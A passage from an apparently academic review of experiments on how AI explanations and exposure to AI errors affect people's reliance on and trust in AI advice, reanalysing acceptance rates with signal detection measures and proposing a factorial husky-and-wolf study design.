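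Compared with the answer alone, the two-sided explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by 7.3 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 7.3 points, so its estimated benefit is 7.3 points whatever share of the AI's answers is wrong. The benefit of the one-sided explanation grows from 4.9 points in the balanced sample to 11.9 points when the AI is right 90% of the time.

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and aren't forecasts, because each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to 19 points for the 6.3-point difference, and from −3 to 25 for the 11.1-point difference. The real reversal could happen at a very different accuracy, or not at all. The calculation also assumes that acceptance rates stay constant, but people may behave differently when errors become rare. An AI that is right on 90% of problems may also make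 mistakes that are harder or easier to spot than those in this experiment.

Participants' opinions of the reasoning traces produce a larger reversal. After each problem, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they said yes, they judged 55.8% of the answers correctly, compared with 66.7% when they said no. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts:

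- When they found the trace helpful, participants accepted 55 of 62 correct answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones.
- When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 correct answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones.

If the AI were right 90% of the time, these rates would give an accuracy of 81% with the helpful traces and 55% with the unhelpful ones. The unhelpful traces led people to reject most answers, which works much better when half of the answers are wrong. Palod and colleagues rightly warn against treating the higher accuracy in their sample as a sign of better explanations.

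### False trust also depends on the error share

The paper's main measure is what it calls false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the same notation:

false trust = (1 − *p*) × *w* / [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*]

In the balanced sample, where half of the AI's answers were wrong, false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) was 40.9% with the two-sided explanation and 47.3% with the answer alone. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would be about 7% and 9%. Someone who accepts answers at random has false trust equal to the AI's error rate, which is 50% in the balanced sample and 10% with the more accurate AI. Low false trust may therefore only mean that the AI made few errors.

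Unlike accuracy, false trust gives the same ranking of the five groups at every error share, because the ranking depends only on the ratio of *w* to *c*. But false trust doesn't count the correct answers that people reject. Palod and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could minimise it by judging every answer to be wrong.

They also claim that reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards significantly increased false trust. By their own definition, false trust was highest when participants saw only the answer, and all four kinds of explanation reduced it. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0% with the one-sided explanation, but acceptance of correct answers rose by more.

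The paper also argues for the two-sided explanation because people who saw it accepted 57.3% of answers, close to the AI's accuracy of 50%. But people who saw only the answer accepted the same share. The comparison also depends on the share of AI errors in the sample, since an acceptance rate near 50% would be far too low for an AI that is right 90% of the time.

### Two more experiments

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger experiment that allows the same calculation. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with the help of a fictional language model called Theta. For each participant, Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination once with a correct answer and once with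 a wrong one. The researchers didn't tell participants how often Theta was right or whether their own answers were correct.

| Theta's answer came with | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy if AI is right on 50% | Accuracy if AI is right on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
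| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

In the balanced sample, people were most accurate with sources alone, and adding an explanation reduced their accuracy by about one point. If the AI were right 90% of the time, adding the explanation would raise their accuracy by five points. The explanation helps only when the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same behaviour that the explanation is slightly harmful or clearly useful, depending on the share of AI errors in the sample.

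However, when participants had neither an explanation nor sources, they accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The researchers think the wrong answers sounded more plausible because they had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. The figures for 90% therefore describe an AI that is usually right about questions that mislead most people, and acceptance rates would probably differ for everyday questions.

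In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) used an error share between these extremes. They asked 121 people whether to approve loans, with advice from a model that was 85% accurate. The advice was right on eight of the 12 applications shown (66.7%). One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the financial outcome the model predicted for each option, and a third saw how much weight the model gave each piece of information about the loan.

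People who saw the predicted outcomes accepted 70.9% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 62.0% for those without an explanation. They also had the lowest accuracy of the three groups, 65.5%, compared with 65.9% without an explanation and 66.9% with the importance scores. If the advice had been right 85% of the time and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, they would have had the highest accuracy, about 76%, compared with 74% and 75% for the other groups. These differences are tiny, and the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups, so the example shows only how easily the order of similar results can change.

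Jakubik and colleagues also show why an overall acceptance rate can't replace separate rates for correct and wrong advice. If the AI is right on two thirds of cases and people follow it on two thirds, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

### Should researchers include extra errors?

The best reason to include extra errors is that accepting everything is a good strategy when an AI is usually right. If the AI were 90% accurate, somebody who accepted every exam answer would be right 90% of the time. All five of Palod and colleagues' groups would be right much less often, and their ranking would depend mostly on how many answers they accepted. Raees and Papangelis likewise object to judging reliance by performance, because people can do well with an accurate system merely by complying with it, without recognising any of its mistakes.

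Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a baseline that reveals this problem. The baseline is how well people would do if they always followed the AI or always followed their own judgement, whichever is better. The paper then separates the losses people incur by following the AI too often or too rarely from those they incur by following it on the wrong cases.

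Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Lai and Tan in which participants tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at the task than the participants that they would have done better by always following it, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI could do better together than either alone.

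An experiment by Bansal and colleagues avoided this by using an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. On multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, people with AI advice did beat the baseline. They followed the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A good explanation should help with this, but the explanations did not noticeably reduce the loss.

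Including more errors also provides more evidence about how people respond to wrong advice. Before its experiment with Theta, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* observed 16 people using ChatGPT on 48 questions, in sessions averaging an hour. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong only 13 times. Participants finally agreed with nine of these wrong answers, which suggests that over-reliance was common. But 13 errors are far too few to compare several kinds of explanation.

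Palod and colleagues would have faced the same problem if their sample had kept the natural error rate of an AI that was right 90% of the time. A group of 25 people judging eight answers each would have seen about 20 wrong answers in total instead of 100. The margin of error for how often people accepted wrong answers would have grown from roughly 10 points to 22.

If researchers add extra AI errors to the sample, the explanation that works best in the experiment may not be the one that works best in use. A sample with the natural error rate measures the average benefit in use directly, and usually more precisely. In the example with 200 judgements per group, the standard error for accuracy would be about 3.5 points at the natural rate, compared with 4.5 points if the researchers reweighted a balanced sample. Reweighting also assumes that people would accept advice at the same rates in use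 as in the experiment, but frequent errors in the experiment may have made them more doubtful of everything the AI produces.

Some researchers go further and show only errors. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants answered three medical questions with a search tool whose AI summary the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The researchers admit that this doesn't represent every real query, but it let them observe whether people accept fluent misinformation. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), the researchers made data-analysis tasks messier so that the AI tools would always make mistakes. They concede that this may have made the tasks less realistic. Showing only errors also makes *p* zero, so the formula for two options reduces to 1 − *w*. An explanation that made people reject all advice would then get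 a perfect score, and the experiment couldn't measure how much correct advice they would reject.

The usefulness of a ranking from a balanced sample also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one, but a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may do much more harm than one who orders an unnecessary second test. With Palod and colleagues' acceptance rates and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the two-sided explanation is better than the one-sided one if accepting a wrong answer is more than about five times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

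If an AI is right 90% of the time, ranking explanations by their results on a balanced sample implicitly treats accepting a wrong answer as nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one. That may be reasonable for medical diagnoses, but probably not for film recommendations. If a paper reports acceptance rates for both correct and wrong answers, readers can redo the calculation with the share of errors they expect and how bad each mistake is in their own setting.

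## Does showing failures test the explanation or only prompt doubt?

If an experiment shows people many AI errors, the errors alone can make them cautious, and researchers can easily attribute that caution to the explanation. One of the best-known experiments in the field has this problem.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

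They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with explanations, which marked the parts of each picture that had counted towards the prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators independently read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

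| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students saw the two errors both times, so the errors alone can't explain why trust fell between the rounds. But the explanations may not be responsible either, because by the second round the students had looked at every photograph twice, and some may have noticed the snow only then. Ribeiro and colleagues had no group that looked twice without explanations. They also had no group with placebo explanations, so they can't rule out that any coloured patches would have made the students look harder.

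The biggest gap is that the students never saw a good classifier. They were right to distrust the one they saw, but a student who distrusted every algorithm would have given the same answer. The newsgroup experiment in the same paper avoids this problem because participants had to choose which of two models would work better, and doubting both wouldn't help them choose.

The mentions of snow are better evidence than the fall in trust, because someone who has merely become suspicious has no reason to bring up snow in particular. Chance is also a less plausible explanation for the rise in these mentions. The paper gives only totals, not how many students changed their minds in each direction, so an exact test can only give a range for each *p*-value. It is between 0.02 and 0.09 for the fall in trust, but no more than about 0.002 for the rise in mentions of snow.

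The totals also show that doubt and understanding didn't always go together. Before seeing the explanations, 17 students distrusted the classifier and only 12 mentioned snow, so at least five distrusted it without identifying the flaw. Afterwards, at least one student mentioned snow but still trusted the classifier.

Almost half of the students had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation, probably because the two errors were so informative. Only those errors could distinguish a classifier that recognised wolves from one that recognised snow, because in the other eight photographs the animal and the background pointed to the same answer. If Ribeiro and colleagues had instead picked two blurry photographs that the classifier got wrong, the students might have become just as doubtful without learning anything about the flaw.

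### Measuring discrimination and doubt separately

When participants decide case by case whether to accept an AI's advice, researchers can use signal detection theory to separate better discrimination from greater doubt. The theory assumes that each AI output seems more or less convincing to the participant, who accepts it if it seems convincing enough. Plotting how convincing the outputs seem gives two overlapping bell curves, one for correct outputs, which seem more convincing on average, and one for wrong outputs. Discrimination is the distance between the curves' peaks, and the acceptance threshold is the point above which the participant accepts an output.

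Berger and colleagues apply this to AI advice by treating accepted correct advice as "hits" and accepted wrong advice as "false alarms". If *H* is the acceptance rate for correct advice and *F* the rate for wrong advice, the standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses to study when language models act, are:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*d′* ("d-prime") is discrimination and *c* is the threshold. (In the accuracy formula, *c* stood for the acceptance rate that is now *H*.) The function *z*, the inverse of the standard normal distribution, converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. If participants accept correct and wrong advice equally often, *d′* is zero. A negative *c* means they accept advice readily, and *c* rises as they become more doubtful.

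Suppose participants accept 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice:

*d′* = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

*c* = −½ (1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77

The researchers then show them a series of AI failures, which makes them more doubtful but no better at recognising errors. Their threshold for accepting advice rises to −0.33, while *d′* stays at 1.03. They now accept 80% of correct advice and 43% of wrong advice.

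In a balanced sample, their accuracy rises from 65% to about 69%, but if the AI is right 90% of the time, their accuracy falls from 85% to about 78%. A researcher with a balanced sample would see less over-reliance and higher accuracy, and might conclude that participants had learned to spot errors. The difference between the two acceptance rates also grows, from 30 points to 37, so a larger difference doesn't prove better discrimination.

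In a balanced sample, participants with this level of discrimination do best with a threshold of zero, which makes them about 70% accurate. Any treatment that raises overly trusting people's doubt toward that threshold will look helpful. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the best threshold is so low that participants using it accept almost everything.

In Lai and colleagues' film-review experiment, by contrast, the filter cut acceptance of wrong advice on the random reviews without reducing acceptance of correct advice. If doubt alone had caused that cut, acceptance of correct advice would have fallen to about 88%. The table compares this result with the example of pure doubt and two other experiments. *d′* and *c* are calculated from the acceptance rates.

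| | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure doubt (invented)**: before | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| After | 80% | 43% | 1.03 | −0.33 |
| **Film reviews**: full highlights | 93.6% | 44.4% | 1.66 | −0.69 |
| Filtered highlights | 95.1% | 31.5% | 2.14 | −0.59 |
| **Exam answers**: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
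| **Used cars**: no explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Written explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 0.35 | −0.49 |

In the film-review experiment, discrimination improved clearly and the threshold rose only a little. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam answers, the two-sided explanation left the threshold almost unchanged, so doubt doesn't seem to explain the improvement in discrimination. But a rough 95% confidence interval for the change in discrimination (*d′*) runs from −0.1 to 0.9, so there may have been no improvement.

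The explanations of car prices mainly lowered the threshold, which fits Mishra and colleagues' conclusion. The small rise in *d′* could easily be due to chance.

Interventions in real experiments can also prompt only doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment in which three interventions all reduced over-reliance in at least some versions but generally failed to make people's reliance more appropriate. The review concludes that measures that slow people down can change how much they rely on an AI without helping them distinguish good advice from bad.

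### When the averages mislead

Most papers report acceptance rates averaged over all participants, and calculating *d′* from these averages can be misleading if participants' thresholds differ. Suppose two participants both have a *d′* of 1.5. The trusting one accepts 96% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, while the doubtful one accepts 40% and 4%. Their average rates are 68% and 32%, which give a *d′* of only 0.94.

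If an explanation moved both people to a threshold of zero, the *d′* calculated from their average rates would rise from 0.94 to 1.5, even though neither had become better at recognising errors. Showing failures could plausibly have a similar effect by making the most trusting participants behave more like everyone else.

Calculating *d′* for each participant avoids this problem but creates another. People in these experiments often see only four wrong outputs, and somebody who rejects all four has an *F* of 0%, for which *z* is infinite. Researchers can instead estimate everything together in a mixed model, like the one for variation between cases:

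*z*(acceptance rate) = −*c* + *d′* × *k*

Here *k* is +½ when the AI is right and −½ when it is wrong. In the model, *c* and *d′* can change when participants see an explanation, and both can vary between participants and between cases.

The formulas for *d′* and *c* also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If some wrong outputs are absurd and others very convincing, the curve for wrong outputs is wider, and a change in threshold alone can change *d′*. Researchers can check the assumption by asking participants how confident they are in each decision, which shows how acceptance rates would change at different thresholds.

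In experiments where participants answer only once, agreement with the AI also depends on how well they can do the task themselves. Berger and colleagues adjust for this by comparing participants who had AI advice with a control group that had none. Suppose 60% of the control group call a car overpriced, and 70% of the advised group do so when the AI also calls it overpriced. The share rose by 10 of a possible 40 points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 25%.

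### The husky experiment with control groups

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) returned to the huskies and wolves in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, adding several of the control groups that the original lacked. They recruited 1,150 people online for experiments on three sets of pictures and randomly assigned them to groups. The husky experiment had 242 participants and again used a classifier that relied on the background.

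Some participants saw pictures with only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw heat maps, made with one of six methods, that marked the regions most important to the prediction. Another group saw maps of whatever stood out in the picture. These maps had nothing to do with the classifier, so they served as placebo explanations to test whether having something extra to look at was enough to help.

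The experiment had three rounds. In each, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without any explanation. The classifier was wrong on half of the examples, so someone who always expected it to be right, or always expected it to be wrong, would predict about half of its outputs correctly. Participants could do consistently better only by learning how the classifier made its decisions, not just by doubting it.

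| Participants studied | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Predictions and placebo maps | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Predictions and SmoothGrad maps | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Predictions and Occlusion maps | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Predictions and Grad-CAM maps | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

People who saw only the predictions did somewhat better than chance, so they probably learned something from the failures. But after 15 examples, they were still less accurate than people who had seen five examples with any of the three kinds of map in the lower half of the table. This makes it unlikely that the students in the original experiment noticed the snow only because they had looked twice. The placebo maps didn't help. The researchers suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the placebo group scored only slightly below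 the group without explanations.

Explanations can therefore reveal this flaw, but not every kind does so reliably. Only the three methods in the table were significantly better than no explanation. The other three also had higher average scores, but the differences could have been due to chance.

Another of the experiments used pictures of kit foxes and red foxes, which the researchers chose because a standard image classifier often confused the two. This let them select examples so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. None of the six kinds of map helped participants predict the classifier's output, even with so many failures to learn from. The researchers think this is because the maps show which parts of a picture influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size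 or colour made the difference. Across the three experiments, the maps tended to help less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. That fits the researchers' theory, but the pattern is based on only three sets of pictures.

Colin and colleagues neither asked participants whether they trusted the classifier nor let them use its advice, so their results don't show whether people who understand a flaw also make better decisions. They also used only one classifier for each set of pictures, which leaves open whether explanations would make people distrust a good classifier.

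### Trust can change when the model stays the same

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, varied the AI's accuracy and the explanations separately. Sixty students reviewed 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each labelled by a simulated AI. The AI made two errors (95% accuracy) for half of the students and twelve errors (70% accuracy) for the other half. Within each half, some students saw no explanations, some saw meaningful ones and some saw meaningless ones.

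The researchers drew the explanations by hand. The meaningful ones marked features such as eyes, ears and snouts, while the meaningless ones marked patches of fur or trees in the background. Fourteen other people rated the pictures, and the researchers kept an explanation only if at least 80% of its ratings matched the intended category.

After the review, the students predicted whether the AI would correctly classify each of 50 new photographs and then estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen meaningless explanations expected significantly more errors than either of the other groups. They also gave lower estimates of the AI's accuracy than students who had seen no explanations. Students who had seen meaningful explanations did not differ detectably from those who had seen none.

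At each accuracy level, all three groups saw the same number of failures, so the meaningless explanations must have caused the extra doubt. The researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on the AI's accuracy, but they could have missed a sizeable difference because they had only about ten students for each combination of accuracy and explanation.

These results suggest that some of the students in the husky experiment may have lost trust because the explanations looked odd, and might have reacted the same way to odd explanations of an accurate classifier. A map that highlights snow is meaningless in Nourani and colleagues' sense, since it marks the background instead of the animal. Losing trust in response to such a map can be reasonable, because people who believe that an AI identifies dogs by the trees behind them have good reason to expect errors on new photographs. But the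 explanations in the cat and dog experiment didn't describe a real model, so the students' doubt was based on false information.

Inaccurate explanations can also worsen performance, as Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) found in an experiment with an AI that recognised activities in videos. Participants did worse with explanations that had many inaccuracies than with accurate explanations or none, and they agreed with the AI less.

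Explanations can also raise trust in a bad model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. The researchers told some participants that the model was 93.7% accurate, which was true. They didn't mention that, because most candidates pass, predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

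The 83 participants each judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and basic information about who had developed it. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of three similar candidates. Everything was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. The charts suggested that it also used grades and test scores.

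People who saw all the additional information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Over-reliance rose from 75.3% to 89.3%. These similar rises would be consistent with a lower threshold for accepting the model's advice, but the paper gives no separate figure for acceptance of correct advice. People who saw all the additional information also reported more trust than those with only the basic information (25.3 against 16.8 on the researchers' scale). People with the least information were the most likely to notice problems with race or gender (12 of 28). Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing.

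Both experiments used a bad model, but trust fell in the husky experiment and rose in this one. That makes it hard to argue that people always become more doubtful when researchers give them more to inspect. But Correll and colleagues didn't include a fair model either, so they can't say whether the extra information would have raised trust in one just as much.

Two other studies suggest that people respond to what an explanation reveals. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 specialists each saw one of several explanations of the same model for bail decisions and said whether they would trust the model. Their trust depended mainly on whether the explanation included race and gender. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations lowered ratings of how well a directly biased AI worked, though they generally didn't affect other trust ratings.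 An explanation that left out the sensitive features could mislead participants in both studies, as happened in the bail study.

Comparing an explanation only with no explanation can't show whether people are responding to its content or just to having one. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) points out that researchers often use a group without explanations as their control. In a laboratory study of a nutrition advice app, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave 30 people either no explanation, a placebo explanation or a real one. The placebos seemed to produce about as much trust as the real explanations, but with so few people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

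*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) ran a similar comparison with two language models as the judges. Their accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo, and the differences were not significant. The result may not apply to people.

### Explanations that contain failures

The failures discussed so far were cases that participants judged, with an explanation added. An explanation can also show similar cases that the AI got wrong. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared this kind of explanation with LIME's word or feature weights. They recruited 26 people, many of them experienced in machine learning. Half predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half predicted people's professions from online biographies.

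Participants first judged 16 cases on their own. They then judged the same cases with the AI's predictions, eight with each kind of explanation, while thinking aloud. The AI was wrong on six of the 16 cases, more often than usual, because the researchers included extra errors to study over-reliance. They didn't train a worse model because its errors and explanations would not have been realistic.

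The examples were the two most similar cases in the training data. Participants saw the AI's prediction and the true answer for each one, so they could tell whether the AI had been wrong about a similar person. Correll and colleagues also showed similar candidates, but they deliberately gave only the true exam results. If they had included the model's predictions, participants could have seen that the model predicted failure for every Black man.

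Participants were more accurate with examples than with feature weights, at 71.1% compared with 60.6% for the income task and 71.2% compared with 64.4% for the biographies. The published counts for the income task make it possible to calculate acceptance rates:

| Explanation | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | 56 of 65 | 32 of 39 | 0.17 | −1.00 |
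| Similar examples | 59 of 65 | 24 of 39 | 1.03 | −0.81 |

With examples, participants accepted fewer wrong predictions without rejecting more correct ones. If the examples had only made them more doubtful, they would have rejected more of both. The counts below combine both tasks and show which examples helped.

| The AI's predictions for the two examples | Final answer correct when the AI was wrong | Final answer correct when the AI was right |
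|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 | (never happened) |
| One wrong | 5 of 22 | 27 of 37 |
| Both right | 9 of 33 | 87 of 93 |

When the AI had misclassified both examples, participants nearly always overruled it and found the right answer. Overruling it was always justified, because the AI had misclassified both examples only in cases where its prediction was also wrong. The doubt was specific to the case. Most participants who had been right on their own said that noticing the two errors made them more confident in their answer. Some who had initially agreed with the AI's wrong prediction changed their minds.

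A single misclassified example was much less useful. It didn't help participants overrule the AI when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, participants gave fewer correct answers than when it had classified both examples correctly. These cases may have been harder, since participants had more often got them wrong on their own. Still, the result suggests that even failures on similar cases can cause unjustified doubt.

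The feature weights could also have given participants reason to doubt a prediction, for example when the evidence for and against it was almost equal. But participants noticed this signal only twice in the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

Chen and colleagues call their quantitative results exploratory. They had no group that saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so they can compare the two kinds of explanation but can't show how much either adds to the prediction alone. Two misclassified examples may also be a less reliable warning in ordinary use, where most of the AI's predictions are right. Suppose they appear in about 30% of cases where the AI is wrong, as they did here, but also in 2% of cases where it is right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, about one warning in five would be a false alarm.

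### A design that separates the two

None of these experiments varied the model, the explanation and the failures all at once. A study that did could use the huskies and wolves again, with eight randomly assigned groups, one for each combination of the following:

- **Model:** half of the participants see a classifier that relies on snow. The others see one trained on photographs with snow behind both animals, so that it has to use the animals themselves.
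- **Explanation:** half see maps of what the classifier really used. The others see maps of whatever stands out visually, as in Colin and colleagues' placebo group.
- **Failures:** half see ten predictions that include two errors. The others see ten correct predictions.

Both classifiers should make the same number of errors in the groups that see failures. Otherwise, participants could tell the bad classifier from the good one by counting its mistakes, without using the explanation. The errors should also be about equally obvious.

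Participants then say whether they trust the classifier, describe how they think it works, and predict its output for new photographs. The two hypotheses predict different results.

| Comparison | If real explanations reveal the flaw | If failures only prompt general doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Real or placebo maps, bad classifier | Real maps lower trust, and more people mention snow | Little difference |
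| Real or placebo maps, good classifier | Real maps leave trust unchanged or raise it | Little difference |
| Failures or no failures | Real maps reveal the snow even without failures | Failures lower trust in both classifiers about equally |
| Predicting the classifier's output | People do better with real maps | Neither real maps nor failures help |

Both hypotheses could be partly true. Failures might lower trust in both classifiers, and real maps might lower it further only for the bad one. The study would measure each effect separately, which the husky experiment couldn't do.

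The most informative group may be participants who see the bad classifier's real maps but only correct predictions. These predictions give them no reason to doubt the classifier, so anyone who identifies the snow probably learned about it from the maps. If participants identify it only when they also see the two errors, the maps help only in combination with the failures, and a study without failures would underestimate how useful the explanation is.

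The eight groups still leave two questions open. Real and placebo maps might both reassure people, and researchers could detect this only by adding groups that see no explanation. The bad classifier's real maps also look odder than the good one's, so trust could fall just because of how they look. Researchers could check for this by adding an accurate classifier whose real maps look odd. Having participants predict the classifier's output also helps, because merely finding a map strange won't improve their predictions.

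Pictures of huskies and wolves are less suitable for measuring whether people accept advice case by case, because many participants can identify the animal themselves. This measurement requires a task that participants can't easily do alone, such as Palod and colleagues' exam problems. Participants would accept or reject new outputs, some right and some wrong, and researchers would calculate *d′* and *c* for each group. If the explanation helps people recognise errors, *d′* should be higher with real explanations than with placebos. If failures only prompt doubt, they should raise *c* and leave *d′* unchanged.

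A study like this needs many participants, because the main question is whether real explanations lower trust more for the bad classifier than for the good one. With the same number of people, the standard error of this difference between differences is twice that of a comparison between two halves of the sample. In the husky experiment, trust fell by 26 percentage points. If real maps lowered trust in a bad classifier by that much and didn't affect trust in a good one, a study would need roughly 460 participants for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Researchers who can't recruit that many could ask each participant to judge several classifiers, some good and some bad, though seeing one classifier fail might make them doubt the next.

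## Does seeing failures change the trust people report?

Many studies rely on trust ratings because they are easy to collect. When people can recognise an AI's errors, their ratings usually fall, and much of the drop comes with the first few errors. But ratings can stay the same while behaviour changes. The most detailed recent experiment on examples and trust can't show whether seeing failures changes reported trust, because its participants never learned when the AI had failed.

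### Five introductions to a skin-cancer AI

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each case included a score for how likely the lesion was to be a melanoma and a map of the regions that had influenced the AI. A separate reliability score measured how closely the picture resembled the AI's training data. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

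Before the task, the researchers randomly gave each person one of five introductions:

- **No examples**
- **Positive examples:** two predictions about which the AI was particularly confident.
- **Negative examples:** two predictions about which it was particularly unconfident.
- **Both:** one confident and one unconfident prediction.
- **Both plus limitations:** the same, with a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture can greatly change the AI's output, even though the lesion is the same.

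Each person then judged one of five packages of 15 cases. Every package contained at least one melanoma and one harmless mole that the AI had classified correctly, and at least one of each that it had misclassified. It also contained a few cases in which the scores and the map conflicted. The researchers drew nine of the 15 cases at random, so the AI's accuracy varied between packages.

After each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction, rate how trustworthy it was, and estimate its accuracy. The researchers averaged the first two ratings. Participants also completed the Trust in AI Scale, a general 30-item questionnaire, before and after the whole task. The table shows both trust measures on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages come from the paper's regression models, before any adjustment for participants' backgrounds.

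| Introduction | Case-by-case trust | General trust scale, after the task |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| Positive examples | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| Negative examples | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| Both | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Both plus limitations | 73.1 | 75.2 |

Positive and negative examples had practically the same effect. People who saw the negative ones reported 1.5 points more case-by-case trust, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 3 points less to 6 points more.

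People who learned about the AI's limitations reported about 6 points more case-by-case trust than people who saw no examples, a statistically significant difference. Evidence of instability would be a surprising reason to trust an AI more, and this group also received more information of every kind. A fairer comparison is with people who saw both examples without the demonstration. That difference was only 1.9 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The paper concludes that disclosing limitations affects how well trust matches performance, but it bases this mainly on comparisons with the group that saw no examples.

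### Unconfident predictions aren't failures

A "negative" example in this study was a low-confidence prediction, which could still be correct. Some participants may even have been reassured that the AI gave a cautious score for a difficult picture. The result therefore suggests that seeing low-confidence predictions has little effect on trust, but it doesn't show that seeing failures leaves trust unchanged.

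The 15 cases did include failures, but the researchers didn't tell participants which predictions were wrong. They had taught participants a short checklist for recognising melanomas, which is hardly enough to catch an AI's mistakes reliably.

The choice of package still made some difference, explaining 6.4% of the variance in people's case-by-case trust ratings. Average trust varied between packages with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Because there were only five packages, the 6.4% estimate is very imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 2% to 40%. Participants couldn't check the diagnoses, so they were probably responding to the scores and maps on the screen. A package with many low reliability scores might receive low trust ratings even if most of its predictions were right.

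On the general scale, the package explained only 0.2% of the variance. The average was 3.93 out of 5 before the task and 3.89 after it. This scale covers qualities such as an AI's integrity and transparency, and 15 skin pictures provide little evidence about those. The best predictor of people's answers was how readily they trusted AI systems before they heard of this one. A researcher who used only the general scale would have concluded that the choice of cases didn't matter.

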